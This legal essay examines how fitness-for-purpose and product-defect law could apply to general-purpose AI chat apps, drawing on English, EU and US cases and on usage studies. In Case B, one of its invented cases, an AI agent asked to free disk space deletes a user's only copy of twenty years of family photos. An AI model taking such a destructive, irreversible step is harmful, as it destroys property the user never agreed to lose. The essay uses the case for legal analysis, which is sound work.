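# What fitness for purpose could mean for general-purpose AI models

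## What do fitness for purpose and defectiveness ask of a product?

Fitness for purpose is a standard in sales law. Goods meet it when they work reasonably well for the common uses of such goods, or for a special use that the buyer made known before the sale. Defectiveness is a standard in product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. A product is defective when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts developed both standards for products whose uses everyone knows in advance, such as trucks, heaters and medicines. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Its users decide what to use it for, often one question at a time.

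### Quality and safety

Courts read implied terms into a contract, including promises about quality that bind the seller whether or not the parties wrote them down. In the United States, for example, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, contains two such promises for sales of goods. One covers the ordinary purpose, which is what goods of that kind are commonly used for. The other covers a particular purpose, which is a specific use that the buyer made known to the seller before buying. Someone who buys a delivery van can expect it to carry parcels along a road without having to say so. If the van must also tow a boat over mountain passes, the buyer has to mention that and rely on the dealer to pick a suitable van.

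A buyer who wins such a claim recovers money for a bad bargain. In *East River S.S. Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered supertankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines after faulty components damaged the turbines. They sued in tort, the law of wrongs outside contract, where the limits on the maker's warranty would not bind them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to stop a product from damaging only itself. The natural way to recover their repair costs and lost income was a warranty claim, which aims to put buyers where they would have been had the turbines worked, whereas tort damages generally return injured people to where they stood before the accident.

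The judges also worried that if the charterers could sue in tort for lost income, the firms that had subchartered the ships and the charterers' customers might do the same. Contract law limits claims to the parties and to losses they could foresee. The court was following a 1965 Californian decision about a defective truck (quoted in *Anthony v. Kelsey-Hayes Co*, Cetient). The judges in that case reasoned that a manufacturer may not leave the consumer to bear the risk of physical injury but, unless it has agreed otherwise, may leave them the risk that the product will not meet their economic expectations.

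The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) sets the European Union's rules on harm from products. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December. Liability is strict, meaning the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

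Only human beings can be injured persons under the Directive, so a company has no claim for its own losses. The Directive covers only three kinds of harm: death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property, except the defective product itself and things the owner uses only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data professionally. Financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

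The European Parliament and Council separate the two standards in recital 30, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. A court that judges defectiveness is to look "not to its fitness for use but to the lack of the safety" which people are entitled to expect or which other legislation requires. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) draws the same distinction in nearly the same words. Under Article 2 of the newer Directive, an injured person also keeps every right that national contract law gives. One event can therefore support both a defectiveness claim and a contract claim, with different things to prove and different losses to recover.

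An English case about an artificial hip, *Wilkes v DePuy International* (2016, published by the National Archives), shows how much the two standards can differ. Mr Wilkes, a builder and plumber, received the implant in January 2007. His surgeon told him that it should last a long time and that he could go back to ladders and roof work. Three years later, the steel stem broke as he was walking out of his kitchen. The hip had plainly failed him, but the High Court judge treated safety as the only test, rather than fitness for purpose or efficacy as such, and observed that no effective medical product is free of risk. The maker had received 26 complaints of broken stems among nearly 133,000 sold, about one in 5,000, and its instructions warned that heavy or very active patients ran a higher risk. The New Law Journal's *Consumer protection* (2017) records that Wilkes lost because he had not shown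 a defect.

The judge in *Wilkes* interpreted "expect" as referring to the level of safety to which people are legally entitled, whatever one patient, or even most of the public, actually expects. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this objective test in 2022, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022). The new Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, but the British statute in *Wilkes* implemented the 1985 directive, and the EU's legislators kept that directive's central phrase in the new definition of a defect.

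Quality and safety overlap in some products. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is useless and dangerous for the same reason, and the Directive requires courts to take that failure into account. The overlap is much wider for a language model, because it produces only text and actions. A wrong answer about medicines is poor quality as soon as it appears, and lawyers treat the same mistake as a safety matter once someone takes a pill relying on it, because they classify it by its consequences.

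### Models, systems and applications

People use the word "AI" for the model, for the app in front of it and for the products that other companies make from it. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has separate definitions in *Article 3*, which the European Commission reproduces online. Under point 63, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications, regardless of how a company markets it. The definition mentions self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, but only as a typical case. It excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The word "competently" implies some minimum quality, though the definition does not tie that minimum to any particular task.

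The model alone is a large file of numbers used to turn an input into an output, and it has no user interface. A general-purpose AI system, under point 66, is a system that runs on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or a company integrates it into something else. In a chat app, for example, the provider (the company that develops and supplies the model) adds an interface, standing instructions and filters. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) describes general-purpose systems as a subset of AI systems and places them outside the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

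A finished application has a narrower purpose than a chat app or a bare model. For example, a company might build a model into a tool that only sorts insurance claims. Such a company is an integrator. The AI Act's nearest term, "downstream provider", also covers a company that builds on its own model. The integrator describes the tool's one use in its instructions and advertising, so a court can learn from them what the tool is for. It would find dozens of uses in the advertising for a chat app, and possibly none in the documents that accompany a bare model.

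### Why both standards lean on a known purpose

Nobody can judge fitness without naming a use. The van that tows badly may be an excellent delivery van.

Defectiveness also depends on purpose, though less visibly. Professor Jane Stapleton, whom the judge in *Wilkes* quoted, objected that the legal definition is at best circular, since it refers to what people may expect without saying what that is. Courts have to decide, and they usually start from what the product is for. People receive an artificial hip to relieve pain and to walk again, so the judge weighed the risk of a broken stem against those benefits. He drew on *Bogle v McDonald's Restaurants* (2002), in which hot drinks had scalded people. Serving the drinks cold would have removed the danger but defeated their purpose. The judge in that case reasoned that customers expect precautions, but not to the point where they can no longer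 buy a hot drink and take the lid off.

A known purpose also helps people test AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, compare general-purpose models with systems trained for one task, such as scoring credit applications. Testers of a credit system know what it should predict and what inputs it will receive. They can hold back some past cases from training and check the system's predictions against what happened. A general-purpose model might write a children's story, draft a contract and produce computer code, and each use carries a different danger. So testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning instead, which the paper describes as a weak guide to how a model will do on any particular real task. Wang and colleagues advise policymakers to regulate the uses and largely leave aside the model's technical properties.

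The AI Act's drafters faced the same gap. They built the Act around a product's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and documentation. Article 3 even defines an AI system's "performance" as its ability to achieve that purpose, so a system with no stated purpose would have no performance to measure. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), written while the EU institutions were still negotiating, noted that GPT-3, one of the best language models of its day, had appeared without an intended purpose in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal. The legislators added rules for general-purpose AI late in the process, after ChatGPT's public release.

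General-purpose AI models do have identifiable purposes. Providers advertise their chat apps for writing, coding, study and much else, and they can foresee that people will ask about their health even if no advertisement mentions it. The difficulty for a court is that there are so many uses, each calling for a different standard. A wrong drug dose, for example, can do harm that a badly scanning limerick cannot. Sales law already has rules for goods with several uses, and courts applying the Directive must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as the maker's intended use, but neither set of rules developed around products with almost unlimited uses.

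### Four cases

Four invented cases, all involving the same general-purpose model, illustrate the division. The model's provider sells the public subscriptions to a chat app that includes an agent, a feature that lets the model operate the user's computer. The provider also sells other companies access to the model over the internet. It put all of this on the EU market after 8 December 2026. In its terms of use, it tells customers to check important answers and not to treat the app as a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant.

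In Case A, a consumer who takes a prescribed blood thinner asks the chat app whether she can add a common painkiller for her back. The app answers yes. She takes both, bleeds internally and spends a week in hospital. Her complaint in contract is that the app was not good enough for a kind of question that many subscribers ask. Her complaint under the Directive is that it lacked the safety the public may expect. The Directive covers bodily injury, but the defect is harder to establish because the provider never presented the app as a way to check medicines.

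**Case B: the photo archive.** A man asks the agent to free some space on his home computer, and it deletes the only copy of twenty years of family photographs. Private data is on the Directive's list too, so he can claim the cost of recovering or restoring the files. He might have had no material loss if he could have downloaded them again free of charge, according to recital 20. If recovery is impossible, most of his loss is sentimental. Article 6 leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law, so two owners of identical archives in different member states could receive very different sums.

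**Case C: the symptom checker.** A start-up tells the provider that it plans to build an app that advises patients on their symptoms. It then buys access to the model and launches the app under its own name. A patient describes his chest pain, and the app advises him to treat it as indigestion. He stays at home and has a heart attack that prompt treatment would have prevented. The start-up, as integrator, gave the model a clear purpose and told the provider about it before buying. The patient has no contract with the provider, but he can claim for his injury under the Directive. The start-up's dispute with the provider, over lost customers and a failed launch, is about the quality of what it bought.

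**Case D: the tax advice.** A design company with four employees asks the chat app how to charge tax on sales to customers abroad. The answer is wrong. The company undercharges for a year and then has to pay the missing tax out of its own pocket, with penalties and interest. Nobody is injured, and no property or data is lost. The Directive gives the company no claim, because it is not a human being and because its loss is purely economic. An owner trading in her own name would have no claim either, because her loss would still be purely economic. The company would have to rely on its contract and show that tax questions are part of a chat app's ordinary purpose, or that it had told the provider beforehand what it wanted the app for.

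## How does sales law judge goods that serve many purposes?

Buyers can put goods such as animal feed, cloth, plastic and oil to many uses, and the same goods can suit one buyer and ruin another. English judges and legislators developed three rules for deciding whose use counts. Under the one-purpose rule, goods pass if they suit any one of the normal uses of their kind. English courts applied this rule until 1994, when Parliament replaced it with the all-common-purposes rule, which requires goods to suit every use for which sellers commonly supply them. Under the particular-purpose rule, which has applied alongside both, a seller who learns what the buyer wants the goods for must supply goods reasonably fit for that use.

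### Fit for one normal use

The Sale of Goods Act 1893 required dealers to supply goods of "merchantable quality" but did not define the phrase. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, in *Sale and Supply of Goods* (1987), traced it to Victorian disputes over whether one merchant buying from another would have thought the goods suitable. Some judges later asked whether a buyer who knew about every hidden defect would still have bought the goods at full price, while others asked only whether the goods were usable for at least one purpose.

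Lord Reid stated the usability test in *Henry Kendall & Sons v William Lillico & Sons Ltd* (1968), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In the summer of 1960, very large numbers of young turkeys died. Investigators traced the deaths to Brazilian groundnut meal, on which a mould had produced the poison aflatoxin. A game farm that had lost many young pheasants sued the local firm that mixed its feed, and the firm settled for £3,000. The firm then claimed against the dealer who had sold it the meal, and that dealer claimed against his own supplier, Kendall.

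By the time of the trial, the trade had learned that cattle could safely eat the contaminated meal if it made up no more than 5 per cent of their feed. The country's largest feed manufacturer was buying such meal untested, then testing it, destroying the worst batches and putting the rest into cattle feed. Lord Reid took "merchantable" to mean commercially saleable. Where traders commonly sold several qualities under one name, he considered even the lowest quality merchantable. Buyers were still accepting contaminated meal under its ordinary name, so he concluded that the meal had been merchantable even though it killed poultry.

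Lord Reid reached that result by counting facts that nobody knew at the time of the sale. A court has to use some later knowledge, or it could never find a hidden defect. He thought it artificial to take account of the poison while ignoring the discovery that cattle could tolerate it. The dealers still had to pay under the particular-purpose rule, because they had known that their buyers would mix the meal into feed for poultry as well as cattle. The Law Commissions also mention a 1970 case in which the House of Lords held that cloth unfit for dresses was merchantable because industry could use it.

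In the Court of Appeal case *Aswan Engineering Establishment Company (M/S) v Lupdine Ltd* (1986), a construction company in Kuwait had bought about 35 tonnes of waterproofing compound in plastic pails. The pails stood five or six high inside shipping containers on a quay in full sun. The temperature inside reached 70°C, the pails collapsed, and the company lost the whole consignment. Experts agreed that pails stacked this way would fail at 60°C but hold at 52°C. The company won its contract claim against the compound's seller, but the seller was in liquidation, so the company also sued the maker of the pails for negligence. The seller also claimed against the maker, and that claim depended on whether the pails were merchantable.

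The trial judge found the pails merchantable as heavy-duty pails for export, remarking that they had nearly withstood the heat of the Gulf. On appeal, the seller's barrister relied on a definition Parliament had added in 1973, which required goods to be as fit as a buyer could reasonably expect "for the purpose or purposes for which goods of that kind are commonly bought". He argued that the plural "purposes" had changed the law, so the pails now had to suit every common purpose. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because exporters had shipped the same pails to other parts of the world without mishap, and the maker did not have to supply pails for the hottest destination unless the buyer asked for them.

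In *Kendall*, Lord Reid and Lord Morris defended the one-purpose rule by arguing that a buyer with a specific need can state it and gain the protection of the particular-purpose rule. They thought it unreasonable to make the seller deliver goods that suited every use if the buyer had not stated such a need.

### Fit for every common use

The Law Commissions recommended the opposite in 1987, though some commissioners had doubts. The Commissions argued that, unless told otherwise, a buyer should be able to expect goods to suit all the purposes for which sellers commonly supply them. A buyer with an uncommon purpose could still disclose it. A seller who knew the goods were unfit for a common use could exclude that use in the description, or the price and other circumstances might make the limit clear.

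The change moved the duty to speak from the buyer to the seller. That makes sense when the seller knows the goods better, since buyers cannot ask about a weakness they have no reason to suspect, but less sense when the seller is equally ignorant. In 1960 nobody had reason to suspect that groundnut meal might contain the poison. Under the all-common-purposes rule, even the most careful dealer who sold it without any indication of its use could be in breach, because poultry feed was one of its common uses.

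The commissioners also wanted to stop courts from judging quality by usefulness alone. They cited a Scottish case about a new car with a slight oil leak that would have cost about £25 to repair. The court had found the car merchantable, partly because many new cars had some defect on delivery. The commissioners feared that, on this reasoning, the legal standard would fall if manufacturing generally got worse, since buyers would come to expect defects. They therefore rejected a test based on buyers' expectations and proposed asking what a reasonable person would find acceptable. Fitness for purpose would become one item on a list that also included safety, durability, finish and freedom from minor defects.

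Parliament adopted most of this in 1994 but replaced "acceptable" with "satisfactory". Under section 14 of the amended Sale of Goods Act, the quality of goods includes, "in appropriate cases", their fitness for "all the purposes" for which sellers commonly supply such goods. Courts must also consider the price, the description and other relevant circumstances.

On the reading in *Balmoral v Borealis*, the words "in appropriate cases" weaken the all-common-purposes rule for the products with the most purposes. A manufacturer of oil tanks had bought borecene, a type of polyethylene. The judge, Christopher Clarke, called fitness for all common purposes "somewhat too wide a test" for a material with a very wide range of uses, which a specialist would transform for its own ends. Sellers commonly supplied polyethylene for oil tanks, but some grades were unsuitable for that use. He treated the material's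 suitability for long-term oil storage as a question for the particular-purpose rule.

A judge at the Royal Courts of Justice followed that reasoning in *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022). Provimi made vitamin and mineral mixtures for animal feed and bought vitamin D3 powder from Stour Bay. It used the powder without trouble in 2013 and 2014, but in 2015 the vitamin disappeared from its poultry mixtures, and Provimi paid its customers large settlements. The judge found that hot weather explained the difference. In one test, about two-thirds of the vitamin remained after eight days at 20°C, but less than a tenth remained at 40°C.

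The powder cost 10 to 20 per cent less than a Chinese alternative, and its label told users to keep it below 25°C. The judge would have found it satisfactory on those facts, but his view did not decide the case because the seller's terms already barred the claim. Both this judgment and *Balmoral* also come from single judges at trial. They still show how a low price and a clear instruction can reduce what a buyer of a versatile product may demand.

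### Fit for the purpose the buyer disclosed

The particular-purpose rule applies when the buyer makes a purpose known, "expressly or by implication". The goods must then be reasonably fit for that purpose, even if it is uncommon, unless the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or judgment or could not reasonably have done so. A buyer can imply a purpose by ordering a propeller for a named ship, for example, or by buying something that has only one obvious use.

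The leading case on reliance is the House of Lords' *Hill (Christopher) Ltd v Ashington Piggeries Ltd (Description)* (1971). Mr Udall, an expert on mink farming, devised a recipe for mink food called "King Size" and asked Christopher Hill, an established feed manufacturer, to make it. The company produced 167 varieties of feed but had never dealt with mink. About 100 farms received the food without serious trouble until July 1961, when mink began dying of a severe liver disease. The food contained Norwegian herring meal made from fish preserved with sodium nitrite, which had produced the toxic chemical DMNA.

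Hill argued that the buyer had supplied the recipe, and the Court of Appeal accepted that the buyer had not relied on the seller to judge whether the food was suitable for mink. The House of Lords reversed the decision. Dawkins's note *Commercial Law* explains that the buyer's partial reliance on the seller was enough. Udall had prescribed the formula, but Hill had selected the ingredients, and a toxic ingredient caused the harm rather than the recipe. Herring meal was not an unusual choice, since the trial judge had found that farmers had fed it to mink for many years.

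Hill then used the same particular-purpose rule to recover its loss from Norsildmel, the Norwegian supplier of the meal. That claim raised the question of how broad a "particular" purpose can be. Viscount Dilhorne thought a customer who asks a shop for animal food has disclosed no particular purpose until he names the animals. Lord Wilberforce accepted that a particular purpose could be broad, but thought a broad purpose reduces the seller's responsibility.

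Lord Pearce had made a similar point in *Kendall*, that the wider the stated purpose, the wider the range of goods that will satisfy it. Lord Justice Lloyd applied this to the plastic pails in *Aswan*. Even if the buyer had told the maker that the pails were for export, a wide range of pails would have been reasonably fit for that purpose, including pails that melt in Kuwait. A buyer who asks for something that can do anything therefore gains less from the rule than one who names a single job. If the job has special demands, the buyer has to state them to hold the seller to them.

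### Why an undisclosed peculiarity defeats the claim

Goods can also fail because of the buyer's own circumstances. In the House of Lords case *James Slater and Hamish Slater (A Firm) and Others v Finning Ltd* (1996), the owners of the fishing boat *Aquarius II* needed a new camshaft, the part that opens and closes an engine's valves. Finning supplied the type that the manufacturer recommended for that engine. It wore out quickly, and so did two replacements. The owners fitted a new engine of a different design and claimed about £662,500.

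Mechanics in South Africa overhauled the old engine and installed it in another boat, which covered many thousands of miles without camshaft trouble. Hundreds of other engines ran well with the same type of camshaft. The trial judge concluded that something outside the engine had caused destructive vibration in *Aquarius II*, though nobody identified it. The owners had told Finning nothing that distinguished their boat from others, and they lost in all three courts.

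The reason is that the buyer relies on the seller's skill, and the seller can apply that skill only to the facts it has. A seller who knows the engine model can choose a camshaft to suit it, but cannot allow for an unknown fault in the hull or the drive shaft. In legal terms, the owners had disclosed the purpose of running an ordinary boat with that engine, and the camshaft was fit for that purpose.

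The Lords relied on *Griffiths v Peter Conway* (1939), in which a woman with unusually sensitive skin had developed dermatitis from a tweed coat made to her order. She lost because the tailor could not allow for a sensitivity he did not know about, and it made no difference that she did not know about it either. Buyers therefore bear the risks that come from their own bodies, property and businesses unless they give the seller enough information to deal with them.

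Hedley (1996), in *Fitness for the buyer's peculiar purpose*, thinks the result in *Slater* was fair but the reasoning strained. The seller's duty is strict. In a 1905 case, a dairy had to compensate a man whose wife died of typhoid from its milk, and taking every care would not have been a defence. In *Slater*, the boat's owners had relied heavily on the seller, and the camshafts were useless to them. Hedley argues that the judges had, without saying so, added something close to a defence for sellers who could not have known about the problem.

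In his view, the question is whether the peculiarity came from the seller's side or the buyer's. The typhoid came from the seller's dairy, while the vibration came from the buyer's boat. He adds that the test gives no clear answer when ordinary goods and an ordinary buyer prove unexpectedly incompatible. He also warns that sellers of food or medicine should not be able to call pregnancy a peculiarity, because buyers pay partly for the seller's knowledge of the more common peculiarities.

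The rule protects buyers least when they share a single supply with many others. In *Hamilton v Papakura District Council and Watercare Services Ltd* (2002), growers in New Zealand claimed that herbicide traces in the town water supply had damaged their cherry tomatoes. A majority of the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, ruled against them because the water met the accepted standards and the growers had not shown that they had made the supplier aware of their special needs. The majority distinguished *Ashington Piggeries*, where the manufacturer had mixed a product for one customer, because here everyone received the same water. A supplier that provides the same product to a whole town cannot easily adjust it for the most sensitive customer, but it can warn that customer or refuse the sale.

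### The American and international versions

In the United States, section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires merchants who deal in goods of the kind sold to supply goods that are "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used" and that pass without objection in the trade under the contract description. Section 2-315 covers particular purposes. It applies when the seller has reason to know, at the time of contracting, both the buyer's purpose and the buyer's reliance on the seller's skill or judgment to choose suitable goods, so the buyer need not have stated either. According to the Code's official comment, a particular purpose must be specific to the buyer's own business, whereas the English rule can also cover an everyday use that the buyer has made known. The comment gives the example of shoes, which people generally wear to walk on ordinary ground, although a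 seller may know that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains.

In *Lewis v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court applied the American rule to oil, a material with many uses. The owner of an Arkansas sawmill had installed hydraulic machinery and asked the local Mobil dealer for the right oil. Mobil supplied a mineral oil without chemical additives. The machinery broke down repeatedly for about two years, until the owner switched to an oil with additives on Mobil's recommendation. The first oil may have been good for other machines. The court held Mobil liable because the company knew that the oil was for a hydraulic system and that the owner was relying on it to choose. The owner had given Mobil enough information to choose a suitable oil, which the boat's owners in *Slater* could not do.

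The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980) governs many cross-border sales between businesses. Unless the parties agree otherwise, Article 35 requires goods to suit "the purposes for which goods of the same description would ordinarily be used". They must also suit any particular purpose that the buyer made known, expressly or by implication, before the contract was made. As in English law, this second duty does not apply if the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill and judgement, or could not reasonably have done so.

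The American Code and the international Convention both refer to "the" purposes in the plural, which most naturally covers every ordinary use, though neither contains the word "all", which Parliament added to the British statute in 1994. The Court of Appeal in *Aswan* refused to read a plural that way, but the British definition of 1973 gave "purpose or purposes" as alternatives. A court applying the Code or the Convention therefore has more room than the *Aswan* court had to require fitness for each ordinary use.

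### Which purposes count as common?

These texts do not list the common purposes of any goods, so courts must decide those purposes as a question of fact. In *Provimi*, the parties disagreed about whether feed makers normally mixed vitamin D3 with choline chloride, an ingredient that attacks it. After hearing experts on manufacturing practice and the seller's own witness, who said he sold choline chloride to all his UK customers, the judge concluded that the combination was not particularly unusual. The trial judge in *Ashington Piggeries* had similarly relied on years of farming practice to find that herring meal was an established mink food.

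This method works when a trade has existed long enough to have habits, but it is less clear when a use is new. The current British wording refers to the purposes for which sellers supply goods, while the American wording refers to the purposes for which people use them. If many customers begin using a product in a way its sellers never promoted, the two wordings could lead to different answers, and neither specifies how many customers must adopt a use before it counts.

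When goods gain a new use, the seller has another way to satisfy the one-purpose rule but another standard to meet under the all-common-purposes rule. The seller can exclude the new use in the description, but only after noticing it, and a seller who excludes every doubtful use may end up promising very little. Courts could also follow *Balmoral* and relax the all-common-purposes rule for very versatile goods, but buyers would then have to go back to disclosing their purposes one by one.

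The Law Commissions insisted that courts should judge goods as they were when the seller supplied them, partly so that sellers would not remain liable indefinitely. A use that becomes common a year after a sale should therefore not put the seller in breach for that sale. But a company that goes on selling the same product makes new promises with each sale, and by then the product may have more ordinary uses. Pails and herring meal acquired new uses slowly enough for judges to ignore this problem. Users of a general-purpose AI model add to its common purposes every month. How should a court decide what those purposes are, and must the seller answer for each new one?

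## Do implied quality terms cover a general-purpose model, and for which uses?

Legislators wrote the rules on common and particular purposes with goods in mind, but a subscriber to a chat app receives no object. The provider runs the model on its computers and sends her the answers. Lawyers have to classify that transaction before they can ask which uses count, because the classification determines the standard of liability. A seller of goods is liable for a bad result however careful it was. A business that supplies a service usually promises only reasonable care and skill, so its customer has to show that someone did the work badly.

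### Goods, digital content or a service?

For consumers, the EU has made this classification largely unnecessary. *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, sets common quality rules for digital content and digital services. Under recital 12, national law still determines whether the contract is a sale, a service, a rental or something else. Digital services include those that allow a consumer to "create, process, store or access data in digital form", and recital 19 gives cloud word processing as an example. A chat app fits that definition because it processes the user's text and returns more text.

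The Digital Content Directive excludes professional services such as translation and legal advice, even if the professional uses digital tools. The exclusion depends on the main subject matter of the contract, and recital 27 describes services that the trader often performs in person. A subscriber to a general-purpose model pays for access to software, and no translator works on her text, so a provider would have a weak argument that she is buying a professional service when she asks for a translation. An accountancy firm's advice would fall within the exclusion even if the firm drafted it with a model.

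Many people pay nothing for their chat app. The Digital Content Directive still applies if they provide personal data, unless the business uses the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law. The sample of conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) excluded users who had opted out of sharing messages for model training. Training a future model is arguably a separate purpose from answering a user's question, so the directive probably covers the contracts of free users who have not opted out. Free users who have opted out may have no such protection, unless the provider uses their data for something else, such as marketing.

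*The Perfect Match* (2025), which analyses the draft of the Digital Content Directive, argues that consumers who do not pay money for a service can still have reasonable expectations of it, but that a price reduction is an unsuitable remedy for them. Under the final text, only paying consumers can claim a price reduction. Free users can demand a correction and, if that fails, end the contract, even over a minor fault, but these remedies do little for someone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

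In the UK, the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has a separate chapter on digital content. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, a research paper had found it unclear whether digital products were goods, services or something else, and had recommended treating them "exactly as physical goods" as far as possible. The chapter's quality terms apply only if the consumer pays for the content or gets it free with something she pays for. Ministers can extend them by order to contracts that supply content in exchange for personal data. Without such an order, a user of a free chat app can claim under the chapter only for damage that the provider's carelessness caused to her device or other digital content.

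The notes treat cloud software as digital content because some data always reaches the consumer's device. Section 39 of the Act covers services where the consumer sends data to the trader's server and receives data back, and it applies the quality terms to everything the trader transmits "on each occasion". The notes' examples are online games and music streaming, but a chat app works the same way. On that reading, each answer must be of satisfactory quality, and even a careful provider could be in breach over one bad answer. A provider could reply that the Act tests whether software works rather than whether a text is true. The notes exclude subjective judgments of artistic value, such as whether a book is well written, but a wrong tax rate is a factual error.

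American law is less favourable to subscribers. The implied promises in the Uniform Commercial Code apply to transactions in goods, which the Code defines as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software could be a good, comparing it to a lecture, which becomes a good when printed in a book. The comparison is weaker for a chat subscriber, who receives no copy of the model, than for a company that buys a copy to run on its own machines. If a court treats access as a service, the customer relies mainly on the promises in the contract, although some courts apply the Code's rules by analogy.

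Business customers can try to negotiate such promises. Vorys' *The Thrust and Parry of New GenAI Warranties and Disclaimers* includes a sample clause in which the provider promises output free of "patently false or misleading results, or hallucinations". The law firm expects customers who want certainty to settle for less, such as a promise of procedures designed to achieve accuracy.

### Does typing a request make a purpose known?

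Under Article 7 of the Digital Content Directive, the service must be fit for any particular purpose that the consumer made known to the trader before or when concluding the contract, provided that the trader accepted it. A user who asks a chat app to help with her tax return has usually made that purpose known too late, because she concluded the contract when she signed up, perhaps a year earlier. She could argue that each monthly renewal is a new contract and that her earlier requests came before it. National law decides when a contract forms, but an automatic renewal looks more like the continuation of one contract. The provider's acceptance is also doubtful. Chat models generate offers to help with almost anything, and a court would hesitate to treat a generated "Of course" as the provider's promise that the app is fit for tax returns.

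Under section 35 of the Consumer Rights Act, as under the British rule for goods, the consumer must make her purpose known before the contract, but the trader need not accept it. The notes add that the trader must be aware of the purpose, so an email sent just before downloading an app would probably not be enough, but an email discussion with the trader would. A request typed into a model is closer to the email sent just before a download, because the trader's staff may never read it. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, used only software to classify the messages they studied, so that no researcher would read them.

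The user has a better argument if the app helped to sell the subscription. Suppose a free user asks the app, her only way to discuss the purchase with the provider, whether the paid plan can handle tax on foreign sales. The app recommends the plan, and she buys it. A company that uses software for its sales conversations should find it hard to deny knowing what customers said in them.

### What do people normally use chat assistants for?

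Most users therefore have to rely on the normal purposes of a chat app. Article 8 of the Digital Content Directive requires fitness for the purposes for which services "of the same type would normally be used". Section 34 of the British Act extends the rule on fitness for all common purposes from goods to digital content. Data on how people use chat apps is direct evidence under the EU wording, while a British court would also look at what providers offer and advertise.

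The companies that make the apps have published the largest studies. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers a week's use of its model Claude, and Anthropic separately searched for Claude conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) provides an independent check, using complete chat histories that they paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share.

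| Study | Sample | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | By mid-2025: practical guidance 29%, seeking information 24%, writing 24%. Whole period: tutoring 10.2%, programming 4.2% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 report | 1 million conversations, February 2026 | In the Claude app: computing and mathematical tasks 35%, personal use 42%, coursework 12% |
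| Anthropic, personal guidance | About 639,000 Claude conversations, March and April 2026 | Personal guidance 6% (about 38,000) |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people, December 2022 to February 2026 | Personal use 55% to 64%, depending on the country |

Writing, tutoring and answering factual questions are normal uses under any interpretation. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses of ChatGPT in the second quarter of 2026, by which time it had more than a billion users.

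The definition of "the same type" matters for coding, which is Claude's most common use but only a small share of ChatGPT messages. If all general chat assistants are one type, coding is a normal purpose of each of them. A provider could propose narrower types, such as assistants for programmers and assistants for everyone else, but it would struggle to maintain that distinction while advertising one app for both. OpenAI acknowledges that the ChatGPT figures in the table, from its *Signals individual data* (2026), probably underrepresent business and technical uses because they exclude company accounts and the coding product Codex.

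A small percentage of messages can still be a very common use. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* adds that 40 million Americans ask ChatGPT medical questions every day. Five per cent of the 2.6 billion daily messages that Chatterji and colleagues counted in June 2025 would be about 130 million. A provider that has counted these questions cannot plausibly claim, as sellers in the older cases could, that it did not know what its customers were doing.

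Shares of messages also understate occasional needs, such as tax questions, which most people have only once or twice a year. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A court deciding whether answering tax questions is a normal use would learn more from the proportion of users who ask one at least once a year than from their share of all messages.

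Another difficulty is how finely to divide the uses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's category of practical guidance does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice, and nobody could test whether a product is fit for a category that broad. When they used software to group conversations without preset categories, it identified health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. Their participants were online gig workers, two-thirds of them men, so the results show that these uses exist but not how common they are in each country. Article 8 does not specify which users determine what is normal. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that practical guidance made up 14.7 per cent of Australian conversations, against 28.8 per cent worldwide, but its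 data came from people who had chosen to use a third-party chatbot and share their chats.

Normal use also includes questions with serious consequences. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that Anthropic's guidance conversations covered health (27 per cent), careers (26 per cent), relationships (12 per cent) and personal finance (11 per cent), and mentions questions about medication doses. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a Stanford laboratory's work on about 250,000 Claude conversations. In more than half, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, most often when seeking legal or financial guidance. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that people normally use chat apps only for trivial matters.

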